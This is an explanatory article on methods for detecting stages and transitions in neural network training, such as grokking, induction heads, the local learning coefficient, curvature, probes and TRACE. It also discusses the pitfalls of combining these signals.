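# Combining Training Signals to Detect Stages in Neural Network Training

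## Training stages and the signals used to find them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on example data. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that any model is a snapshot of a process, and that a science of AI has to study that process as well as the finished model.

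Training is often uneven. A network may train for thousands of steps with little visible change and then acquire an ability within a short window. To describe this, researchers use signals, which are numbers such as the loss that they can compute at every checkpoint. A stage is a stretch of training in which the chosen signals behave in one consistent way, and a boundary is the training step at which a method separates one stage from the next. The same training run may therefore divide into different stages when researchers choose different signals.

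### Grokking and induction heads

Modular addition works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add numbers modulo 113. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the test pairs, which means it had memorised its examples. Test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). This delayed move from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

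Nanda and colleagues then analyzed the trained network and found that it adds by rotation. It represents each number as angles on a circle at five "key frequencies", combines the rotations using trigonometric identities and reads off the answer. They used this finding to define two losses that measure the mechanism directly. Restricted loss keeps only the key-frequency parts of the network's output, so it falls as the rotation method develops. Excluded loss removes those parts and evaluates the remaining output on the training data, so it rises once the network starts to depend on them.

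With these measures they divided the run into memorisation (up to epoch 1,400), circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) and cleanup (9,400 to 14,000). During cleanup, weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removes the memorised solution. Test loss stays flat throughout circuit formation and drops only in cleanup, so anyone watching test loss alone would date the change some 8,000 epochs after the mechanism began to form. Modular addition is still a standard benchmark. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026), for example, uses addition modulo 37 to test a new signal.

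Induction heads in language models are the other stock example. An attention head is a component that lets the model draw on earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) when it predicts the next one. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) scored heads for this behaviour on repeated random sequences, using a measure called the prefix-matching score. It also tracked how much a model gains from context by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th.

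In models with more than one layer, both measures changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The gain from context rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 and stayed there, and the training loss showed a small bump in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed none of these changes. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that a single layer could form them. With this change, one-layer models acquired the ability they had lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. This experiment is much stronger evidence than the curves changing at the same time. For their large models, they had only 15 checkpoints, and they concede that changes coinciding at such coarse spacing are weaker evidence.

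The event has two stages. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. Heads that attend to the previous token, which the induction heads need as input, began to strengthen between steps 6,500 and 8,500. The induction heads followed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The heads involved had started to work together even earlier, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

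### Loss curves and probe scores

The loss is the easiest signal to obtain, since training computes it anyway. Researchers usually plot training loss, measured on the examples the network learns from, alongside test loss, measured on examples it has not seen. Both are averages, so they can hide changes in particular skills. Olsson and colleagues point out that a language model learning arithmetic would barely change the overall loss curve. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which a smooth total loss hid abrupt gains in particular skills, which became visible only when the researchers split the loss by type of example.

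A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a chosen property from a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers. The probe score measures how well it succeeds. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on ten textbook algorithms and probed for the intermediate results that a programmer would expect to need, such as the carry bit in binary addition. They fitted a separate probe for each layer and token position on 10,000 held-out examples, and did the same on networks with random weights as a baseline. On several tasks, the probes could predict such results while the task loss was still nearly flat.

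A network may not use a property that a probe can read from its activations. Naidu and colleagues tested for this by deleting the probed direction from the activations. Removing the carry bit lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points on 16-bit addition and 75 on 64-bit addition. Removing another readable feature, a bit of the first number in the sum, made no difference at 16 bits but lowered accuracy by 93 points at 32 bits. A rise in a probe score is therefore good evidence that information has appeared in the network, but weaker evidence that an ability will soon appear. Researchers also have to know in advance which property to probe for.

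### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) requires no such foreknowledge. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings produce the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain it through volume. Picture the loss as a landscape, with a height for every possible setting of the weights, and suppose that the network sits at the bottom of a valley, at weights w₀. Now take all the nearby settings whose loss is within a small margin ε of the minimum, and call their volume V(ε). As the margin shrinks, so does the volume, and the LLC, written λ, is the exponent that governs how fast:

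V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

(The full formula has an additional logarithmic factor in some cases.)

In a model with two weights, if the loss is w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc and λ is 1, so shrinking the margin 10,000-fold shrinks the area 10,000-fold. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and the same change in the margin shrinks the area only tenfold. The second landscape is more degenerate, meaning there are far more ways to move the weights while barely affecting the loss. A lower LLC means more degeneracy and a simpler network, in the sense that the network takes fewer bits to specify. Lau and colleagues describe λ informally as the number of extra bits it takes to halve an already small error.

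Nobody can measure that volume directly in a space of millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling:

λ̂(w₀) = nβ · ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w₀) )

Here w₀ stands for the weights at the checkpoint, n is the number of training examples and Lₙ is the average loss over them. E[Lₙ(w)] is the average of Lₙ over many weight settings w sampled near w₀. The sampling favours low loss, and β, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly; Lau and colleagues set it to 1/log n. The probability of drawing w is proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²), where γ sets the strength of a pull back towards w₀. The method measures how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, and the LLC is low if the loss hardly rises.

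A short calculation shows why this recovers the exponent. If the loss along one direction is c·wᵏ, with k even, and we ignore the pull, the average of nβ·c·wᵏ under the sampling distribution is exactly 1/k for any c. A quadratic direction therefore contributes 1/2, a quartic one 1/4, and a direction with no effect on the loss contributes 0. The volume definition gives the same contributions.

The sampler starts at w₀ and takes repeated small steps, each combining a gradient computed on a random batch of data, the pull towards w₀ and some random noise. This takes a lot of compute. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint of their small language model, which took about 200 GPU hours, though later runs with fewer chains took about two hours each on a TPU. The estimate is also sensitive to the sampler's settings. A badly chosen step size makes it explode or stops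 it from converging, and too weak a pull lets the sampler move to a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative.

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network halfway through training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable curves when the estimator's pull toward the current weights was strong enough, and they used plateaus in those curves as boundaries. They consider it an open problem why this works. It is also easier to match boundaries to events after the fact than to predict them, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

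### Curvature statistics

Curvature is an older way to describe the landscape around a checkpoint. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures this curvature. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. The number of entries is the square of the number of weights, so researchers usually estimate a summary of the matrix. One summary is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues and measures total curvature. Another is the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature along the most sharply curved direction.

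Curvature takes less compute to estimate than the LLC, but it is an unreliable substitute because the two can change independently. Multiplying the loss w₁² + w₂² by 100 raises the trace of the Hessian from 4 to 400 but leaves the LLC at 1. The losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have zero second derivatives at the origin, but their LLCs there are 1/2 and 1/4, respectively.

The signals also gave different results in a real training run. Hoogland and colleagues tracked both statistics for a transformer that learned to do linear regression from examples in its input, and three of the four LLC boundaries were not recognisable in the curvature curves. Because those boundaries came from the LLC, the comparison shows that the signals differed but can't by itself show which was right. That would require independent evidence of when the network changed.

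### What makes a transition known

A known transition is a change whose timing someone has established independently of the detector under test, usually in one of three ways.

*Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures*, a 2026 conference paper, introduces a multilingual version of modular addition designed to produce successive transitions during training. The share of data in each language controls how much these transitions overlap.

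A mechanistic measure tracks the internal mechanism responsible for an ability. Restricted loss and the prefix-matching score are examples, as is the "induction strength" in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), which is a head's attention to the right label minus its attention to the wrong one. Induction strength rose as the loss suddenly fell. Such measures are convincing, but they require first understanding the mechanism, which has been done for only a few tasks.

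A behavioural threshold is much easier to apply. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, gave language models 91 simple tasks and dated each skill to the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed level, such as 80%. The models acquired the skills in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. This consistency disappeared when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score. The dates therefore depend partly on the choice of threshold. The spacing of checkpoints also limits their precision, and Liu and colleagues had only about 20 checkpoints per model.

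These methods can give different dates for the same run. In the grokking example, the generalising mechanism starts to form at epoch 1,400, but test accuracy does not approach 100% until after epoch 10,000. A detector that places a boundary at epoch 1,500 is only 100 epochs late if judged by the mechanism, but more than 8,500 epochs early if judged by test accuracy. The comparison can also be biased if a signal is not independent of the measure that defines the known transition. For example, if test accuracy defines the transition, test loss has an advantage over the other signals because both are computed from the same test predictions.

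### Combining the signals

Researchers have tried or borrowed four ways of using several signals together. The simplest is to plot the curves on one time axis and look for a stretch where many change at once, as in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). Voting detects boundaries in each signal separately and keeps those that appear in enough signals. Joint detection fits one segmentation to all the signals at once, looking for shared changepoints, which are times when the signals' statistical behaviour changes. A hidden Markov model (HMM) assigns each checkpoint to one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical signal values. *Latent State Transitions in Training Dynamics*, by Hu, Chen and colleagues, proposed this approach, with grokking and induction heads as motivating examples.

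The central question is whether any of these finds known transitions better than the best single signal, chosen on runs other than those used for the test. Combining signals could help or hurt. Averaging four signals with equal and independent noise halves the noise. A change that appears at equal size in all four then stands out twice as clearly as before, but a change that appears in only one shrinks to a quarter of its size, so it stands out half as clearly as it did in that signal alone. Real signals all come from the same weights, and any noise they share makes both results worse.

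Averaging is a crude way to combine signals, and better methods exist largely to avoid this trade-off. It is hard to say from direct evidence whether they succeed, because no published study appears to have combined loss, LLC, curvature and probe scores in one detector and compared it with the best single signal.

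## What each signal counts as a boundary

Researchers need a rule for finding boundaries in a curve, and the usual rules mark different moments in the same change. For the LLC, they look for plateaus, where the curve briefly flattens. For the loss, they usually take the point of steepest fall. For a probe score, they set a threshold, such as 90%, and for a curvature statistic, they may take a peak. The resulting boundaries can be far apart even when the signals have no noise.

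### The plateau rule for the LLC

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the plateau rule in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the journal version of the study discussed above. They estimate the LLC at each checkpoint and fit a smooth curve through the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that does not require them to choose the curve's shape in advance. They then compute the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step and place a boundary wherever the size of the slope reaches a local minimum below a small threshold.

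This rule catches turning points, where the LLC stops rising and starts to fall, and pauses, where it nearly stops changing and then continues in the same direction. The logarithm affects what counts as a pause, because the slope against log time equals the slope per step multiplied by the step number. A drift of one LLC unit per 10,000 steps has a slope of 0.1 at step 1,000 and 5 at step 50,000, so under the same threshold the early drift might count as a plateau while the late one does not.

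The reason for choosing plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics. As the number of training examples n grows, Bayesian inference concentrates on the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ log n

where L is the loss in that region and λ is its LLC. A region with lower loss but a higher LLC takes over once n/log n exceeds the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss. If the LLC is 10 higher and the loss 0.01 lower, that happens at about 9,100 examples. Between such takeovers inference stays in one region and the LLC stays constant, so a plateau separates one change from the next.

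Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues use this argument only as an analogy. The takeovers it describes raise the LLC, so it does not explain the several stages they found in which the LLC falls. They regard a full explanation of those stages as an open problem.

### The stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues applied the rule to the two-layer language model described earlier and to the linear regression transformer, which had about 50,000 weights. Each input to the regression transformer contained example pairs (x, y) from a hidden linear function, and the network had to predict y for a new x. The rule gave five stages for each network.

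| Stage | Training steps | Main change in the network | Change in loss | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and uses word position | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthen | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form | −0.40 | +8.62 |
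| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | −0.34 | +1.77 |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples | −0.32 | +21.4 |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples | −2.21 | +149 |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights shrink to zero | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers | −0.05 | −44.1 |
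| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | No significant change found | −0.029 | +3.56 |

The researchers found the boundaries first and then searched for changes in the network that matched them. Some matches are close. For example, the language model's predictions most closely matched those of a table of word pairs at around step 900. Other matches are looser, such as the previous-token heads, which kept strengthening through both stage 3 and stage 4. Training again with different random seeds gave similar boundaries.

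A one-layer language model also learned word pairs and began to use position at step 900, but this was its second LLC boundary because the LLC had already dropped between steps 400 and 900. Matching the two runs' boundaries by order would therefore pair the wrong events. Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate why the earlier drop occurred.

Dividing each stage's change in the table by the number of times the step count doubles within it gives an average rate on a log time axis, which allows a rough check of which boundaries are visible in the loss. The language model's loss fell by 0.43 per doubling in stage 2, 0.47 in stage 3, 0.40 in stage 4 and 0.22 in stage 5. By this measure, the boundary at step 17,000 is visible in the loss, but those at 6,500 and 8,500 barely are. The LLC rose by 7.9 per doubling in stage 2, fell by 4.1 in stage 3 and rose by 8.6 in stage 4, so its direction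 changed across both of the earlier boundaries. Stage averages can hide brief features, and the loss did have a visible bump after the LLC's drop in stage 3.

For the regression network, the loss fell by 0.42 per doubling in stage 2 and by only about 0.04 in each later stage. That makes the boundary at step 40,000 obvious and leaves no trace of those at 126,000 and 320,000. (The first boundary in each run does not allow this comparison, because a stage that starts at step zero contains no definite number of doublings.)

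*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) lists applications of LLC estimation to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but the evidence it cites for learning stages still comes from small transformers.

### Where curvature gave different dates

The trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian missed most of the regression network's LLC boundaries, but both levelled off at around steps 20,000 and 120,000, according to an earlier version of the paper by Hoogland and colleagues. The later plateau is close to the LLC boundary at 126,000, but the earlier one falls in the middle of stage 2, where the LLC rule marks no boundary.

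The plateau at step 20,000 may still reflect a real change. At about step 23,000, the network stopped getting better at using the later examples in its input, although it kept improving on the earlier ones. The way it handled unusually large inputs changed at about the same time. The curvature plateau may therefore mark a change that the LLC rule missed, though this match, like the matches for the LLC, was made after the fact.

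Other researchers place the boundary at a spike in curvature. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks the commutator defect, a curvature measure based on how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. The networks were trained on the SCAN benchmark, which involves translating short commands into sequences of actions. Grokking counted as complete when test accuracy stayed at 98% or above for three evaluations in a row. Of the 13 runs, 12 grokked, and in 11 of those the defect spiked detectably before accuracy reached the threshold.

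The lead depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. At a learning rate of 0.001 the lead was 53% of the time to grokking, and at 0.00001 it was 97%. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports the same pattern for modular addition, where the spike began about 30,000 steps before grokking at a learning rate of 0.0001 but at about the same time as grokking at rates of 0.003 and above. A combined detector therefore cannot correct for the lead by subtracting a fixed number of steps.

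### Steep falls and thresholds

A steep fall in the loss often comes at the end of a longer process. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that transformers gradually learn where to attend while the loss is still flat, and only then does the loss drop rapidly. Intervening on attention significantly changed the length of the plateau, so this learning affects when the drop comes.

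Plateaus in the loss can also be informative. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies networks that learn to predict a token from several tokens before it. Their test loss plateaued at levels that matched the loss of simpler predictors that use fewer of those tokens. A plateau in such a run corresponds to a solution that researchers can identify, and the network moves from one solution to the next during a steep fall. Researchers who mark the falls will report boundaries at different times than those who mark the plateaus on the same loss curve.

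Thresholds have a different weakness. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) distinguishes between fitting the training data, learning the useful feature and reaching high test accuracy. In the simplified setting it analyzes, a network can learn the useful feature almost perfectly while leftover fitting to irrelevant parts of the input keeps its accuracy below the threshold, so the boundary comes very late or never.

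*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) measures this gap by tracking a number that falls as a network's internal representations develop. Across the tasks and networks tested, roughly 20% to 80% of the drop came before the onset of grokking when measured on training data, and 5% to 50% when measured on test data. If networks strictly memorised first and learned useful representations only later, there would have been almost no drop before the onset.

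Some signals change at the same time. In *Less is More* (2025), the local dimension of a language model's representations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, began to drop just as validation accuracy began to rise. This match depends on dating both changes from when they start. If the rise in accuracy were dated from when it reached a high threshold, the drop in dimension would appear to come first.

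Reported lead times should be read carefully for the same reason. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that one signal separated disturbed training runs from healthy ones about 8 epochs before a measure of accuracy did, but notes that this figure depends on thresholds chosen afterwards and one random seed per condition.

### Preparing signals for combination

Even with sensible boundary rules, the signals need some preparation before anyone can combine them. Each choice changes how much influence a signal has.

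All the signals need the same time axis. Suppose researchers save 100 checkpoints of the language model above at even intervals over its 50,000 steps. Only one, at step 500, falls before the boundary at 900. If they space the same number evenly in log time, starting from step 100, about 35 fall before it. Log spacing therefore gives far more data points for early changes and fewer for late ones.

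Signals also come at different intervals, since the LLC takes much more compute than the loss. If the loss is available every 100 steps and the LLC every 1,000, it is safer to keep only the checkpoints that have both than to fill the gaps in the LLC by linear interpolation, although this gives up some precision in the loss. With interpolation, nine out of ten LLC values are not measurements, and a method that treats them as measurements will greatly understate their uncertainty. Interpolation also spreads a sudden jump over the whole 1,000-step gap.

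Smoothing can reverse the apparent order of two signals. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) compares validation loss with the spectral gap, which measures how far the main direction of recent weight changes stands out from the others. Validation loss appeared to change first when the gap was computed with a window of 10, but the gap appeared to change first with a window of 20.

When a method averages signals, their changes can cancel, and no fixed choice of signs prevents this throughout the language model's run. In stage 2, the loss fell by 27% of its total range and the LLC rose by 39% of its own, so averaging the changes directly gives only 6%. Flipping the sign of the loss raises the average to 33%. But in stage 3 both signals fell, so the same flip makes them cancel and leaves an average change of less than 1%.

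Using the absolute size of each change avoids the cancellation, but random ups and downs then no longer average out to zero, so a noisy signal appears to be changing all the time. A better solution is to let each signal have its own typical level in each stage, as joint detection and HMMs can, because the signs then don't need to be aligned.

The signals also have different units, so researchers have to choose a common scale. One option is to divide each signal by its total range over the run, but large early changes then dominate. Stage 1 accounts for 46% of the language model's LLC range and 52% of its loss range, which leaves little of either range for the formation of induction heads. Dividing by range can also let one signal largely determine the average for a particular stage. In stage 4 of the regression run, for example, the LLC moved by 26% of its range and the loss by only 2%. Standardising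 by the overall spread of values, as published HMM studies do, has much the same effect.

The alternative is to divide each signal by its noise. Suppose, for illustration, that the noise in the regression run was 0.005 for the loss and 10 for the LLC. The stage 4 changes are then 10 noise units for the loss and 4.4 for the LLC, so the loss has more influence. This scaling favours signals that researchers can measure precisely, even if other signals are more informative about the transition.

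It also requires a good estimate of the noise. Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed at every checkpoint, so each LLC estimate used the same batches of data and the same sequence of random noise. This made the curve smoother, but errors that neighbouring checkpoints share do not show up as roughness. Anyone who judges the noise by roughness will therefore underestimate it and give the LLC too much weight.

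Finally, a method can work with levels (the values themselves) or with slopes. Slopes are noisier. If a signal changes steadily over ten checkpoints, the difference between neighbouring checkpoints is only a tenth of the full change, while subtracting one noisy value from another increases the noise by about 40%. Relative to the noise, the change is therefore about 14 times smaller in the slopes than in the levels. However, a slow, steady drift can look like a series of separate changes in the levels, while in the slopes it is a single stage.

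### A toy example

The effect of the boundary rules is easiest to see without noise, as in this invented example. A network acquires one ability between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The completed share of the change is 3x² − 2x³, where x runs from 0 to 1 over those steps, so progress starts slowly, speeds up and slows down again. The loss falls in proportion to this share. The LLC rises in proportion to it, with a brief plateau at each end. The probe score rises with it from 50% to 100%, and curvature peaks at step 1,200.

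| Signal | Boundary rule | Boundary (step) | Share of change completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | Plateau | 1,000 and 2,000 | 0% and 100% |
| Curvature | Peak | 1,200 | 10% |
| Loss | Steepest fall | 1,500 | 50% |
| Probe score | Crosses 90% | 1,713 | 80% |

Every signal is accurate, but the boundaries they give for the transition span 1,000 steps. Any two boundaries are at least 200 steps apart, so a voting method with a tolerance of 100 steps would find no agreement and might miss the transition.

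Taking the median date does not solve the problem. With one date per signal, the median is step 1,350 (28% of the way through the change) using the LLC's starting plateau, or about step 1,607 (66%) using its final plateau. Nothing in particular happens in the network at either step. More checkpoints or better estimates would not help, because the differences between the dates do not come from error.

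A common definition would help much more. If the boundary is the step at which a signal has completed half of its change, it falls at step 1,500 for the loss, the LLC and the probe score. This definition still does not fit curvature, which rises and then falls back. It also suits the analysis of finished runs better than monitoring during training, because the midpoint can be dated only after the whole transition is over. In a real network, the midpoints could still differ because some parts of the change happen before others. Averaging the dates would hide this lag, which is evidence of how the network learns.

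## Reading several curves together

Most researchers who track several signals combine them only by eye, and call it a transition when several curves change at once. They reason that each signal has its own flaws, so a change that appears in several of them probably comes from the network. This works only if one signal could have changed without the others, which is often doubtful in the published examples.

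### TRACE

TRACE is a set of signals for following how small language models learn grammar and meaning. In *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) trained three transformers with about 110,000, 339,000 and 749,000 weights on 25,000 artificial sentences such as "noun2 verb3 noun5". A generator built each sentence from a template that fixes every word's part of speech and its role in the event, such as agent or location, so the labels are exact. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and averaged results over at least five random seeds.

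They summarised curvature with a new score:

C = Tr(H) / √r, where r = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) and pᵢ = |hᵢ| / Σ|hⱼ|

Here Tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian and the hᵢ are its largest eigenvalues. The effective rank r is roughly the number of directions that share the curvature. Four eigenvalues of 3 give a trace of 12, an effective rank of 4 and a score of 6. A single eigenvalue of 12 gives the same trace but an effective rank of 1, so the score is 12.

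The score is hard to interpret because a low effective rank raises it, and Aljaafari and colleagues read the two differently. They treat a low effective rank as a sign of abstraction, meaning that the network represents roles and not just particular words, but a high score as a sign of memorisation or reorganisation. A falling score therefore clearly fits their account only if it falls because the trace does.

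The next signal was intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the network's activations vary. The estimator measures the distances d₁ and d₂ from each activation vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, then divides 1 by the average of log(d₂/d₁) over all the vectors. In high-dimensional data the two neighbours are almost equally far away, so the logarithm is small and the estimate is large. For example, an average of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10.

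The researchers also trained probes on the finished model's activations to read parts of speech and roles from each layer, then applied them to earlier checkpoints. A rise in probe confidence could therefore mean either that the information had just appeared or that it was already there and had changed to the format the finished model uses. Probes trained on networks with random weights scored near zero, which shows that the models learned the information during training but doesn't show when.

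In all three models, the curvature score peaked early and then fell, while intrinsic dimension rose and levelled off. Aljaafari and colleagues defined the transition as the point where the two curves cross. It came at around step 5,000 in the largest model and after step 30,000 in the smallest. The crossing remained when they removed the feed-forward layers or left only one attention head per layer.

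At the crossing, probe confidence in the largest model dipped in the middle layer, rose in the last layer and stayed stable in the first. The accuracy of the model's outputs improved quickly and levelled off early in training. Aljaafari and colleagues had predicted a surge in these linguistic measures, but they interpreted the dip as reorganisation and the early rise in accuracy as a separate phase of learning. Almost any pattern would count as agreement under such a loose standard. The results could have contradicted a more specific prediction, such as "confidence will rise in every layer within 1,000 steps of the crossing".

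### Why a crossing is not a boundary

The crossing has a more basic problem, because curvature and dimension have different units. The two invented series below change at a steady rate, so neither contains a transition. The last four columns give each curve's height as a share of the plot's height.

| Step | Curvature score | Intrinsic dimension | Curvature, axis 0–100 | Dimension, axis 0–10 | Dimension, axis 0–20 | Dimension, axis 0–40 |
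|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 80 | 4 | 80% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 6 | 60% | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 8 | 40% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The curves cross at step 3,000 if the dimension axis runs to 10, at step 4,000 if it runs to 20, and at about step 4,800 if it runs to 40. If it runs to 60, they don't cross.

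Even when both curves are plotted on one axis, the point where they cross depends on the units. Measuring the loss in bits instead of nats multiplies the curvature score by 1.44 but leaves the dimension unchanged, which moves the crossing. Rescaling each curve to run from 0 to 1 removes the units, but then a curve that falls from 1 to 0 must cross one that rises from 0 to 1, so the crossing is not evidence that anything happened during training.

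This also affects comparisons between models. The smallest TRACE model had a lower intrinsic dimension than the others. Halving every dimension value in the table, like doubling the axis, would move the crossing from step 3,000 to step 4,000 without changing the timing of either curve. The small model's lower dimension may therefore account for some of its apparent delay. Dating each curve separately, for example by its midpoint, would avoid the problem because those dates do not depend on the axes.

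### Dropping a signal that does not fit

The original TRACE hypothesis also included mutual information, which measures how much information the activations contain about the input. Aljaafari and colleagues expected it to fall at the transition. Their estimates were very unstable and did not consistently line up with the other signals, so they left it out of the main results. They suggested that mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and that abstraction may involve reorganising information more than discarding it.

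The curves in the paper's appendix give a less clear-cut picture. The medium model had a pronounced dip at the transition, and so did most pairs of neighbouring layers in the large model. According to the paper, the timing of the dips "often aligns" with the transition.

Researchers can reasonably drop a signal if it is unstable, which they can check by repeating the estimate at a single checkpoint without looking at the other curves. Disagreement with the other signals is a bad reason to drop one, because removing the signals that disagree makes the rest agree more. Suppose four unrelated signals each have a 30% chance of changing near a given step. Three signals chosen in advance would all change there 2.7% of the time. If researchers may drop one of the four after seeing the curves, the chance of being left with three that all change there rises to 8.4%.

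TRACE also cannot show whether combining the signals worked better than using the best one alone. The corpus provides exact labels for the words but no independent record of when each model learned the roles, and Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much each signal contributed. Tracking all the metrics increased the largest model's training time from 34 to 139 minutes.

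### Signals computed from the same counts

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* makes a stronger claim for agreement between curves. The researchers trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. At each checkpoint they generated text and marked a word as correct if it appeared in the training corpus. They then split the text into 21-word windows and counted the correct and incorrect words in each.

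They computed two statistics from these counts. The index of dispersion, which is the variance divided by the mean, equals 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at random. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the whole distribution of counts is from a Poisson distribution. Both statistics had a cusp, or sharp point, between steps 230 and 250. At about the same time, the number of different incorrect words peaked and the average length of correct words grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The loss curves stayed smooth. The researchers concluded that so many simultaneous changes rule out an artefact of the metrics.

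However, the metrics are far from independent. Every word in a 21-word window is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts add up to 21 and have the same variance. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the mean number of correct words is 21p and the variance is 21p(1 − p). The dispersion, which is the variance divided by the mean, is then 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. At 20% correct the two values are 0.8 and 0.2, and at 80% correct they are reversed.

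The researchers interpreted this swap as the signature of a phase transition, but a network that improved gradually would produce it too, and the KL divergences would swap in the same way. The share of correct words alone could explain the long-run trend in all four curves.

A steadily rising share would produce smooth curves, so it does not explain the cusps. The KL divergence for correct words also peaked while their dispersion was close to 1, so the distribution had an unusual shape that the variance did not capture. Something may well have happened around step 240, but both statistics come from the same counts, and the vocabulary and word-length measures come from the same generated text, so a short period of repetitive output could affect all of them. Because the measures agree, a quirk in one formula is an unlikely explanation. Ruling out a problem with the text or the labels would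 require a signal that uses neither, such as the LLC.

The changes are also further apart than they first appear. The researchers match the cusps to a snapshot of common words at step 350 and to faster growth in correct vocabulary between steps 250 and 400. Counting them all as one event widens the window from 20 steps to 170, or 28% of the run. The researchers could have avoided this by deciding beforehand how close two changes must be to count as simultaneous.

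### When the signals disagree

A reader who looks only for agreement between curves can also miss the most interesting part of a run. *Triple Phase Transitions* (Nakagi, Tada and colleagues, 2025) tracked three scores during the training of language models with about 7 billion weights. The benchmark score was the share of multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly. The probing score measured how well the right answers predicted the activations of individual neurons, whereas a probe usually predicts the answers from the activations.

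The brain-encoding score measured how well a model's activations predicted human brain activity. Six people had watched 8.3 hours of films and television in a brain scanner, and the researchers gave the models written descriptions of the same scenes.

| Training tokens | Brain encoding | Probing | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1–10 billion | Sharp rise | No transition reported | Sharp rise |
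| About 10–300 billion | Fall | No transition reported | Little progress |
| Over 300 billion | Slight rise | Sharp rise | Sharp rise |

Nakagi and colleagues attribute the first rise in benchmark scores to the models learning to follow instructions. Only an exact match counted as correct, so a model that had learned to reply with a single letter could score points by guessing. The later rise came when the models learned to solve the problems.

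The brain-encoding score fell in the middle period, which suggests that the network was still changing even though the benchmark curve alone makes that period look like a pause. A direct comparison of activations supports this, since they were similar within each period but differed substantially between periods. All three scores rose together only in the last period, so a rule that required them to move in the same direction would have missed the two earlier changes.

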